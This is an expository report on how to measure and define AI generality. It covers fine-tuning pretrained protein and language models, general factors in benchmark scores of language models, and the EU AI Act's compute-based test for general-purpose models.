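Adapting a pretrained protein model can take very few laboratory measurements. In *Low-N protein engineering with data-efficient deep learning* (2021), Surojit Biswas and colleagues began with a language model pretrained on more than 20 million protein sequences. They trained it further on relatives of a green fluorescent protein, then fitted a simple statistical model to measurements of as few as 24 mutants. They used the result to search ten million candidate sequences. The best candidates from a single round were as active as mutants that earlier projects had found through large-scale screening. The method also worked on an unrelated enzyme.

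The figure of 24 counts only laboratory measurements, which are the expensive part. The unlabelled relatives were also new data for the model, so a budget that counts every example would be much larger. The smaller figure is right for a laboratory that pays for each measurement, but it isn't comparable with the number of examples in a test where all the data are free.

Amir Motmaen and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had added a classifier to AlphaFold 2 and trained the combined model to predict which protein fragments bind to certain immune-system proteins. The model was nearly as accurate as a leading method built for this task, and it also did well on other families of binding proteins. AlphaFold 2 is therefore less narrow as a starting point for training than as a finished predictor, though the known adaptations of this kind all involve proteins.

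### Is the generality in the weights?

*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) seemed to show that pretraining could carry over to almost any task. Kevin Lu and colleagues took GPT-2, a language model trained on English text, and froze nearly all of its weights, training only the input and output layers and a few small sets of parameters in between, about 0.1% of the total. The frozen model learned to do logical operations on strings of bits, recognise handwritten digits, classify photographs and sort proteins by how they fold. On most of these tasks, it did about as well as a transformer trained in full from scratch.

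If that result were sound, a language specialist would have had great latent generality that took very little adaptation to use. Lu and colleagues also ran a control with frozen random weights. The random network reached about 92% on the digits, compared with 98% for the pretrained one. On the protein task, which had more than 1,000 possible folds, it reached about 9%, compared with 13%. Much of the performance therefore came from the architecture and the newly trained layers, and the pretrained weights added a smaller part.

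Later the same year, Danielle Rothermel and colleagues showed in *Don't Sweep Your Learning Rate Under the Rug* that the frozen model's apparent parity in the main comparison depended on poorly chosen learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the weights. With better learning rates, pretrained transformers matched or beat training from scratch on every task tested, but only when all the weights could change. Language pretraining therefore seems to help outside language by providing a good starting point for further training, rather than a universal processor that works unchanged.

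Voita and Titov's results suggest that the relative contributions of weights and architecture also vary by task. They kept ELMo's trained word-level layer, replaced the layers above it with random ones, and measured description lengths for several language tasks. The last column gives the share of the trained layers' improvement that the random layers achieved.

| Task | Word-level layer only | With random layers | With trained layers | Share achieved by random layers |
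|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 462,000 bits | 294,000 | 192,000 | 62% |
| Grammatical relations | 175,000 bits | 106,000 | 74,000 | 68% |
| Types of phrase | 1,149,000 bits | 1,081,000 | 570,000 | 12% |

Mixing in information from neighbouring words, which even random layers do, apparently helps a great deal on its own in identifying parts of speech. Identifying types of phrase depends far more on what the upper layers learned. Anyone who claims that a pretrained network is general "because of its architecture" or "because of its training" therefore needs to name the task.

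### Adaptation speed as the main metric

Two works from 2026 propose making adaptation central to how the field measures progress. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* proposes measuring AI by how quickly it acquires new skills. It argues that the number of possible skills is unlimited, so nobody can test them one by one, while any definition based on learning has a clear metric. It rejects OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

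The same problem affects speed. A tester can time a system only on particular tasks, up to a particular level of skill, and must then combine the results. If one system learns forecasting in an hour and protein design in a month, and another does the reverse, which one counts as faster depends on how the tester weights the two tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined "utility" precisely, but consider the choice of definition largely irrelevant to their argument. That may be true of their case for specialisation, but the metric needs a definition of utility because that definition determines which tasks the tester times.

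The paper's main example, AlphaFold, also fits the metric poorly, because a frozen network has no learning speed to measure. AlphaFold's training pipeline or an adapted version could have one, but the paper doesn't report it for either.

In the other work, Kriuk turns the count of human-chosen settings into an index:

(1 − h / h_max) · ρ

where h is the average number of settings that people must choose for each task, h_max is the number for a system that experts tune by hand, and ρ is the system's performance relative to that expert-tuned system, from 0 to 1. A system that needs 10 settings instead of 50 and performs 90% as well scores 0.72. Time, examples and compute don't appear in the formula, so a system that needed a million examples and no settings could get a perfect score. So could AlphaFold 2, if the tasks were all single proteins, because its users choose almost nothing when they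 submit a new sequence.

Kriuk's separate definition of transferability is more useful because it treats performance on new tasks as a function of a budget that counts both examples and human decisions. For Aurora, the budget would include the years of CAMS data and the weeks that engineers spent on each adaptation. A system that could choose its own data and training schedule would get credit for saving those weeks, which a count of examples alone would miss.

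### Why a test gives only an upper bound

C(M, t) is the cost of the best possible way of adapting a model, but a test tries only a few ways. If a team brings Aurora to the passing level with five years of data, the true cost is at most five years of data, since a better method might need only one. A failed attempt shows even less, because it sets a lower bound only for the method tried. Whitney and colleagues' result of "more than 31,936" examples applies to their particular classifier and training method, and another method might need fewer.

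The saving from pretraining is even harder to measure, because it compares two such costs. Suppose a pretrained model needs 1,000 examples and an untrained copy needs 10,000, a tenfold saving. A better way to train the untrained copy would shrink the saving, and a better way to fine-tune the pretrained model would increase it, so the measured saving is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Rothermel and colleagues reversed a published conclusion by changing only the learning rates, so a careful tester should put equal effort into tuning both models.

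A test can show that a specialist model is adaptable but can hardly show that it isn't. For example, AlphaFold 2's measured latent generality rose when Motmaen and colleagues published their binding classifier, although the original weights had not changed since 2021.

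## General factors across benchmarks and the classification of single systems

A tester can apply most of the measures above to a single system, but psychologists who study general intelligence start from a population. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor, g, accounts for the pattern. Researchers have since found an even stronger factor in the benchmark scores of language models. This factor summarises how those models differ, but we can't use it to determine whether any one system is general.

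### Extracting a factor from a table of scores

Suppose five language models take tests in mathematics, law and protein structure, with these invented results.

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Proteins | Factor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 10 | −2.0 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 20 | −1.2 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 15 | −0.4 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 30 | 1.6 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 25 | 2.1 |

To get the last column, we first put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Model E's 60 in mathematics becomes (60 − 40) / 14.1, or 1.41. The correlation between two tests is then the average product of their standardised scores. It is 0.9 for mathematics and law, 0.8 for mathematics and proteins, and 0.6 for law and proteins. Psychologists call a table with only positive correlations a "positive manifold".

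Next we look for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between models, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Here it is

F = 0.62 · mathematics + 0.57 · law + 0.54 · proteins

F is the first principal component, and a model's value of F is its factor score. The three standardised tests each have a variance of 1, so their total variance is 3. F has a variance of 2.54, so it explains 85% of the total. A test's loading is its correlation with F, which is 0.98 for mathematics, 0.91 for law and 0.86 for proteins.

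Factor analysis in the strict sense models each score as a loading times an unobserved factor, plus an error term for whatever is specific to that test, such as a confusing answer format. Principal component analysis has no error term, so a benchmark's quirks can be mistaken for ability. The percentages from the two methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

Item response theory does a similar job for single questions. It gives each system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

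p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where c is the chance of guessing correctly and a is how sharply the question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. With five answer options (c = 0.2) and a = 1, a system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 60% of the time, and a system two units above it succeeds about 90% of the time. Ability and difficulty share a scale, so a tester can compare systems that took different tests, provided that enough other systems took both. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this kind of linking in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. For each benchmark, a logistic curve from Epoch AI converts a value of the index into an expected score.

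### One factor or several

Early studies found different numbers of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. The average correlation between task scores was 0.56, but three factors described the data better than one. They interpreted the factors as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next word (31%), and reasoning (17%). Models with extra training in following instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, which is hard to explain with a single ability. However, the sample had barely more models than tasks, and the statistical fit was poor.

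Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one dominant factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They had removed near-copies from an initial set of 3,862 models. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and the general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for people.

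This result comes from a model that Ilić and Gignac chose after exploring the data, because the one they had planned, a general factor with four narrower abilities below it, gave impossible negative variances. Nine of the 12 tests were parts of a single benchmark, MMLU, and the scores for health and ethics correlated at 0.98. Ilić and Gignac accept that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflict between findings of three factors and of one as a sign that these studies did not meet the method's preconditions, such as having tests that cover nearly all the relevant abilities.

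In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. The first principal component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained 97%, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). Ruan and colleagues used the components of weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on more complex tasks, and these predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or training compute. A factor can therefore be useful for forecasting regardless of what causes it.

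Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests, including computer use, video and games. The first component explained only about half the variance, though every benchmark contributed to it positively. A second, borderline component gave positive weight to tasks in which a model acts as an agent and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI attributes this to Anthropic's focus on agents that write code. The models named date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

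### How firm the factor is

The general factor exists partly because newer models are better at almost everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. For the 19 models with complete results on five of the benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each score, the share fell to 77%.

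Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and the correlation was nearly as high across categories (0.68) as within them (0.79). But it warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart would rank the same way on almost any test.

Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm the change, but they are too few even to suggest it, because if four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would still explain roughly 60% of the variance on average.

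Another of Krakauer's results is partly a product of arithmetic. After removing the first component from the five-benchmark data, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and took this as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general factor. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights on that component, so the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, which alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The exceptions, 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

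Kearns analysed a much larger sample of 4,395 models, tested on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the tests. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, so Kearns suspected that it reflected size rather than an ability. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which takes size into account, no single factor dominates, and the two largest explain 41% and 36%.

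However, the single factor disappeared because Kearns had also rescaled the scores, not because of the adjustment for size. The rescaling stretched out differences near the top and bottom of each test, and it gave nearly the same split (41% and 37%) without any adjustment for size. Because the 72% factor splits in two when the scores are rescaled, it is weak evidence for a single underlying ability.

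| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |

The smallest sets of tests have the largest shares, though the methods differ too much to prove a pattern. Rankings also contain measurement noise. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses factor analysis to separate this noise from differences in capability among more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which also supplied Kearns's data.

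### Are better systems more general?

Spearman also compared the strength of g in groups of different ability. The average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a group of normal ability. He inferred that general ability matters less as people become more able, a claim now known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Critics reply that abler groups often vary less in ability, which by itself lowers the correlations.

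In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) looked for the same effect in AI. He used results from a 2015 competition in which 23 programs played 49 video games that their developers had not seen. Each game had five levels, making 245 tasks, and each program tried every task five times. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, and a single factor explained 22% of the variance. The competition was meant to encourage general game-playing, but its programs were mostly good at different games.

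He then sorted the programs by average score, calculated the correlations separately for weaker and stronger groups, and found no clear trend. Easy games may not reveal differences between strong programs, so he repeated the analysis with harder tasks for stronger groups. The official game levels were useless for this because they had almost no relation to how often programs won. When he ranked the tasks by how often programs failed them, the correlations rose slightly with ability, but the rise was statistically significant for only two of the six group sizes he tried.

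The second experiment used 400 short programs with randomly chosen instructions. Each program controlled an agent in a row of cells containing 0s and 1s, which changed at every step according to a fixed rule. Each of the 256 possible rules served as a task. The agent could move and change cells, and it earned more reward when there were more 1s around it. The average correlation between tasks was 0.125, and one factor explained 16% of the variance.

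Hernández-Orallo suspected that the correlation arose because a program that keeps writing 1s does well under many rules. He therefore rewarded 0s instead of 1s in half of the tasks and gave the programs access to their rewards. With 256 random programs, the average correlation fell to 0.004 and the factor explained 1% of the variance. When he matched the difficulty of the tasks to the ability of the programs, the correlation again rose very slightly for the more able groups.

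Neither experiment supports the law of diminishing returns for AI. Hernández-Orallo suggests that correlations might instead grow as systems become more able, but says that two cases with weak programs can't establish this. Later studies of language models found much higher correlations, but they used completely different populations and tests, so they don't confirm his suggestion.

### Correlations without a common ability

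The random programs show that a modest general factor can come from one trick that happens to work in many tasks. Psychologists have long known of other ways tests can correlate without a single general ability causing it.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small, independent abilities, or "bonds", and that tests correlate because they have some bonds in common. Suppose there are 100 equally important bonds and each test uses 60, picked at random. Two tests will share about 36, and their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor, although no single bond affects every test. In a language model, the bonds might be thousands of facts and procedures, many of which are useful for both law and history.

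The mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, explains the correlations by growth. Abilities begin independently but help one another develop, as reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. In a simple version with two abilities,

x₁ = k₁ + m · x₂ and x₂ = k₂ + m · x₁

where x is the final level of an ability, k is the level it would reach alone and m is how much the other ability contributes. If m is 0.5 and the two values of k are unrelated but vary equally across the population, the final levels correlate at 0.8.

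Commercial incentives could also explain the general factor in language models' scores. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on each skill separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, and suggests testing the question with an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data. If scores on it still followed the general factor, separate preparation for each test would be a less likely explanation. However, as with Claude and protein sequences, outsiders may not know what a model was trained on.

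### From a population to one system

Even a factor with a single real cause would not show whether a particular system is general. Suppose we test chess engines of varying strength on openings, middlegames and endgames. The stronger engines will probably do better on all three, which would produce a strong general factor even though every engine can only play chess. The same would probably happen if we tested many weather models on GraphCast's 1,380 forecasting targets.

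Benchmark scores can show no general factor even when every system can do every task tested. If five systems all score 100 on every test, their scores don't vary, so there are no correlations to calculate and no factor to find.

In 2003, Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden made the related argument that a factor describing differences between people doesn't by itself support claims about what happens inside any one person. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, models with high mathematics scores may also have high law scores, but training one model on more mathematics won't necessarily raise its law score.

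A factor score can't be used to classify a single system as general or specialist because, like any weighted average, it doesn't separate generality from capability. The same is true of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Adding AlphaFold 2 to the table

AlphaFold 2 has a score on a protein test, but it can't take the tests in mathematics or law. One option is to compute the general factor from the tests that every system has taken. That leaves only the protein test, so there are no correlations between tests. The "general factor" is then just the protein score, and AlphaFold 2 ranks far above every other system on it.

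Another option is to leave AlphaFold 2 out, as published studies usually do with systems that have many missing scores. Burnell and colleagues excluded models that were missing three or more tasks, and Epoch AI required at least eight benchmark scores. This is reasonable for comparing language models, but it removes the systems whose generality is in question here.

Epoch AI fills the remaining gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models. Judging by proteins, model D is the most similar to AlphaFold 2. If we filled AlphaFold 2's gaps from model D alone, AlphaFold 2 would receive 50 for mathematics and 70 for law, even though it cannot read a question in either subject.

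The last option is to enter zeros for the missing scores. If we keep the original scale and weights, AlphaFold 2 gets a factor score of 1.2, between models C and D, because its protein score is so far above the others. But the result depends on the number of language tests. If we add another test with the same scores as law and recalculate the weights, AlphaFold 2 falls to −1.6, between B and C. With two such tests, it falls below all five models. A real set of benchmarks contains many tests of language and perhaps none of protein structure, so AlphaFold 2 would get the score of a very weak chatbot.

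Including AlphaFold 2's row in the calculation changes the factor. With the original three tests and zeros for missing scores, the correlation between mathematics and proteins drops from 0.8 to −0.6, and the correlation between law and proteins drops from 0.6 to −0.8. The first component still explains 85% of the variance, but the protein test now has a negative weight.

| System | Factor score without AlphaFold 2 in the sample | With AlphaFold 2 in the sample |
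|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Model B | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Model C | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Model D | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Model E | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| AlphaFold 2 | – | −3.3 |

The factor now mostly separates language models from AlphaFold 2, and a better protein score lowers a system's result. Model A moves from last place among the language models to just above B because it is worse at proteins. Adding one row has this much effect because the table is small. In a table with thousands of language models, AlphaFold 2 would hardly change the factor, but the factor would then describe only language models.

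Adding GraphCast and Aurora to the table, along with a weather test, would cause the same problem. Both would have meaningful factor scores in a population of weather models, but the scores would measure forecasting skill rather than generality.

### Person-fit statistics

One possible fix is to measure how well a system's answers match the pattern its ability predicts. Psychologists do this with person-fit statistics, for instance to find test-takers who copied answers or misunderstood the instructions.

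Suppose that, under item response theory, a system has chances of 90%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 10% of answering five questions correctly. The probability that it answers only the three easiest correctly is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 26%. For only the three hardest, the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02%. Both results are three out of five, but the second is about 1,300 times less likely. A common person-fit statistic takes the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers and compares it with the value expected for a system of that ability.

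Hernández-Orallo mentions in the 2019 study that a better fit could indicate a more general system, an idea he credits to David Stillwell and Aiden Loe. AlphaFold 2 would fit badly because, if it scored zero on everything it can't read, it would fail the easiest language questions but pass protein questions that every language model fails. The fit statistic would distinguish it from a weak chatbot, which a factor score would not.

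A bad fit shows that a system is unusual, not that it is narrow. A person taking the same tests might also fit badly, because questions that are hard for language models can be easy for people. A language model that had memorised the answers to one difficult benchmark might fit badly too. But a program that fails every question can fit well, as a system of very low ability.

The result also depends on which systems are in the sample. AlphaFold 2 might look normal among protein models, since many of them do poorly on the same kinds of protein, and GraphCast might look normal among weather models. The individual metric of generality that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in 2021 avoids this dependence if the tester can set difficulty without using a population's scores.

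## Drawing the line in law with the EU test for general-purpose AI models

A researcher can report generality as a matter of degree, but a regulator has to decide whether a legal duty applies. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The maker of a specialist model has none of these duties, though other parts of the Act may cover products that use the model. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

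### What the definition leaves open

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other systems. The Act doesn't specify how much generality is significant, how many tasks make a wide range or how well a model must perform them. It also gives no rule for when two tasks are distinct, so merging or splitting tasks can change whether a model qualifies.

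The Act's recitals explain the law but can't override its articles. Under Recital 98, models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale, which means learning to predict some parts of the data from others, without human labels. GraphCast, with 36.7 million parameters, is too small. But Aurora has 1.3 billion, and it learned to predict the next state of the atmosphere from over a million hours of data, so it arguably meets every condition, as does a large protein language model that learns by filling in missing amino acids. Read literally, the recital therefore classifies as general-purpose some systems that most people would call specialists.

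### Four ways to recognise a general-purpose system

The drafters had struggled to draw this line before the Act became law. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) warned that the Act's draft definition might cover even linear regression, a basic statistical method. They cited a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups thought their systems were general-purpose and another 13% weren't sure. They compared four approaches to defining the category.

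**Quantity** means the number of distinct tasks a system can do. One proposal would require about ten tasks from an official EU list. No such list existed, but possible substitutes include an American database of occupations with 19,500 task statements, which treats "recommending" and "advising on" economic policies as separate tasks. AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast would probably match only a few entries on such a list, and Aurora perhaps four. A list with a separate entry for each weather variable could bring GraphCast close to ten.

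**Performance** means counting only the tasks a system does well. Uuk and colleagues give the example of a crude autocomplete program, which could in theory finish a complex report, but badly. This requirement removes weak generalists but barely changes specialists' counts, because specialists excel at the few tasks they do.

**Adaptability** is how easily a system can take on new tasks. Uuk and colleagues classify a face-recognition program as having a fixed purpose because it is useless without an image and its training limits what else it can recognise. They count both fine-tuning and prompting as ways to adapt a system. If fine-tuning counts, there is a good argument that Aurora is adaptable, since small teams adapted it to four kinds of forecasting in four to eight weeks each. The argument for AlphaFold 2 is weaker because its known adaptations all involve proteins. If a system has to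 pick up the task from instructions or a few examples, as a language model does, none of the three specialist systems qualifies.

**Emergence** is the appearance of new abilities as developers make a model larger or train it for longer. Most known examples come from language models. A protein language model's ability to score mutations might qualify, since nobody trained it for that, but the ability would also have to appear with larger models or longer training. Uuk and colleagues warn that a lack of observed emergence doesn't show that a system is narrow, so this approach can't establish that AlphaFold 2 or GraphCast is.

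Uuk and colleagues suggest that passing an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches should be enough for a system to count as general-purpose, although they think the approaches work best together. Many systems would qualify under this rule. Aurora could qualify through adaptability alone, even though they also want to exclude narrow systems.

### The Commission's test

The Commission chose none of the four. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July of that year, it judged that a precise list of tasks was not feasible and set a criterion that companies can check easily. A model should count as general-purpose if

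- its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and
- it can generate language, as text or audio, or else images or video from text.

The compute figure is roughly the amount developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes testing abilities directly, but compute is much easier to estimate.

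The Commission's draft set the threshold at 10²², according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its reference examples were academic or non-profit research projects and were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

A company can estimate the compute of a typical large language model as

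C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. It can also multiply the number of processors by the training time, the peak speed of each processor and the share of that speed actually used. For one common processor, the Commission assumes 300 trillion operations per second at 50% use. With those values, GraphCast's four weeks on 32 chips come to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and Aurora's two and a half weeks of pretraining on 32 processors to about 7 × 10²¹. Both are far below the threshold.

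They would fail the test with any amount of compute, because they don't generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It considers that no other kind of output gives models such a wide range of abilities. It included models that make images or video from text because they allow flexible content, although it accepts that these models usually do less.

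The guidelines work through several specialist models, nearly all with 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, ten times the threshold.

| What the model was built to do | Meets the criterion, according to the Commission | General-purpose if it does only this well |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Yes | No |
| Read text aloud | Yes | No |
| Sharpen or repair images | Yes | No |
| Make music from text prompts and lyrics | Yes | No |
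| Play chess or video games | No | No |
| Model weather or physical systems | No | No |

The image examples don't quite fit the Commission's wording. The criterion covers models that make images from text. A model that sharpens photographs takes images as input, so it should fail the criterion unless it also takes text prompts.

The first four rows show that the criterion has exceptions. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or can't perform a wide range of distinct tasks, while a model that fails it is general-purpose if it has significant generality and can perform such a range. In a disputed case, a company therefore has to rely on the wording of Article 3(63), which leaves these terms undefined. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) argues that the vagueness, though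 probably deliberate, leaves companies uncertain. The guidelines also don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. DLA Piper (2026) lists the rules on general-purpose AI among the parts that remain in place. A technical standard could provide a more exact test, but the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

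### Errors in both directions

The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Under this proxy, the speech and music models would be wrongly classed as general-purpose, and the exception exists to correct such errors.

Errors of exclusion are harder to notice, because a company whose model falls below the threshold has little reason to examine it further. One of the Commission's reference models is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute was 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it passes with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The parameter criterion in Recital 98 gives the opposite result in both cases, since only the larger model has a billion parameters. Errors of exclusion will probably become more common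 as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, has a similar effect. The Commission doesn't require developers to count the compute that went into the large model, so the small one can gain abilities that its own compute total doesn't reflect.

A large biological sequence model is the hardest case for the test. Suppose a protein language model has 10 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion amino acids. By the Commission's formula, that takes about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold. It is unclear whether the strings of letters it outputs count as text. Under the guidelines, "text" includes computer code, but they don't mention proteins or DNA, and none of their examples comes from biology.

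The model is probably outside the criterion. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate and reason, which a string of amino acids doesn't allow, and the nearest example is the model of physical systems. Someone could still invoke the exception, because researchers can use one such model to score mutations, propose new proteins and help predict structures. The definition doesn't settle whether these are distinct tasks or parts of a single one. If the developer also trained the model to describe proteins in English, the model would meet the criterion, and the developer would have to argue that it was narrow.

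Whether a model counts as general-purpose also matters for safety, because the Act's stricter duties for models with "systemic risk" apply only to general-purpose models. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A biological model that falls outside the definition of general-purpose is exempt from the stricter duties, however much compute it used and however dangerous its outputs might be.

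### Scoring generality directly

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) outlines a more direct test. It is the full version of the framework presented at the NeurIPS conference that year. The Commission's research centre published it as an outside study, not as official policy.

Burden and colleagues start from 14 cognitive abilities and keep the four domains they consider most relevant: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They concede that another selection could be defensible. A tester then scores the model in each domain with ADeLe, the method that rates the demands of each question, and combines the results in one of two ways:

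- Take an average of the scores and compare it with a threshold.
- Set a threshold for each domain and require the model to pass enough of them, for instance three out of four.

The choice of average can determine whether a model with uneven scores counts as general-purpose. Suppose a model scores 6 in three domains and 2 in the fourth. Its arithmetic mean is 5, its geometric mean about 4.6 and its harmonic mean 4. With a threshold of 4.5, it counts as general-purpose by the arithmetic and geometric means but not by the harmonic mean.

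The choice of average made little difference for the 15 language models in the illustration, because each model's abilities were fairly even. The threshold mattered much more. Eight of the models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5, whichever average the tester uses. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
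| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.09 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.70 | Yes | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 | No | No |

Burden and colleagues write that a threshold of 4.0 fits regulators' expectations and captures models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, though they don't prescribe a threshold. Yet GPT-4o scores just below 4.0 in their own results. A threshold of 4.0 would also exclude Llama 3.1 405B, which is far above the Commission's compute threshold, while including a distilled model with about a thirtieth as many parameters.

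These results are odd because an average of abilities measures capability as well as generality. GPT-3.5 Turbo fails because it is weak, not because it is a specialist. The pass/fail rule has the same problem, though the Act's requirement that a model perform "competently" gives some reason to exclude weak generalists.

Burden and colleagues propose tying each level to human performance to make the scores easier to interpret. For example, one person in 1,000 could solve a problem at level 3. Confirming level 5 directly would require testing about 100,000 people, so they suggest estimating the higher levels from results at the lower ones.

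### Systems without language

AlphaFold 2 would never reach the scoring stage, because the protocol first excludes models that can't receive instructions for flexible tasks. Instructions don't have to be in words, and a few worked examples are enough. AlphaFold 2's alignment of related sequences gives the network more information about a protein, but it can't make the network do anything except predict a structure. GraphCast's weather maps can't change its task either. Developers can fine-tune Aurora for a new task, but that changes its weights rather than instructing the finished model.

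This exclusion avoids the absurd result of scoring a protein model zero for verbal comprehension, and gives a sensible reason for calling all three systems narrow. But it also assumes that a general system must accept instructions. Article 3(63) doesn't mention instructions, so a pretrained network that engineers could easily adapt to dozens of unrelated products might satisfy its wording even if the network never accepts a prompt. Uuk and colleagues' adaptability approach could include such a network, while this framework would exclude it from the start.

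A system without language can still be scored if it learns from examples. Burden and colleagues want testers to match the test to the kinds of input and output a model uses, and they count competence in one format as enough. The small networks that solve ARC-AGI's coloured grids infer a rule from a few example pairs, so they might pass the first step and earn scores for abstraction and logical reasoning. A sufficiently good puzzle solver could count as general-purpose under a lenient rule requiring only two domains, which Burden and colleagues mention as a possibility, but a rule requiring three would probably exclude it. All the published illustrations use language models, so nobody has yet had to design equivalent tests for grids, proteins or weather maps.

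### Exemptions outside the EU

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also excludes specialist models. As passed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only if they were trained on broad data, were designed for general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A weather model trained with that much compute would presumably be exempt because of its purpose. The law's wording is as open to dispute as the EU's.

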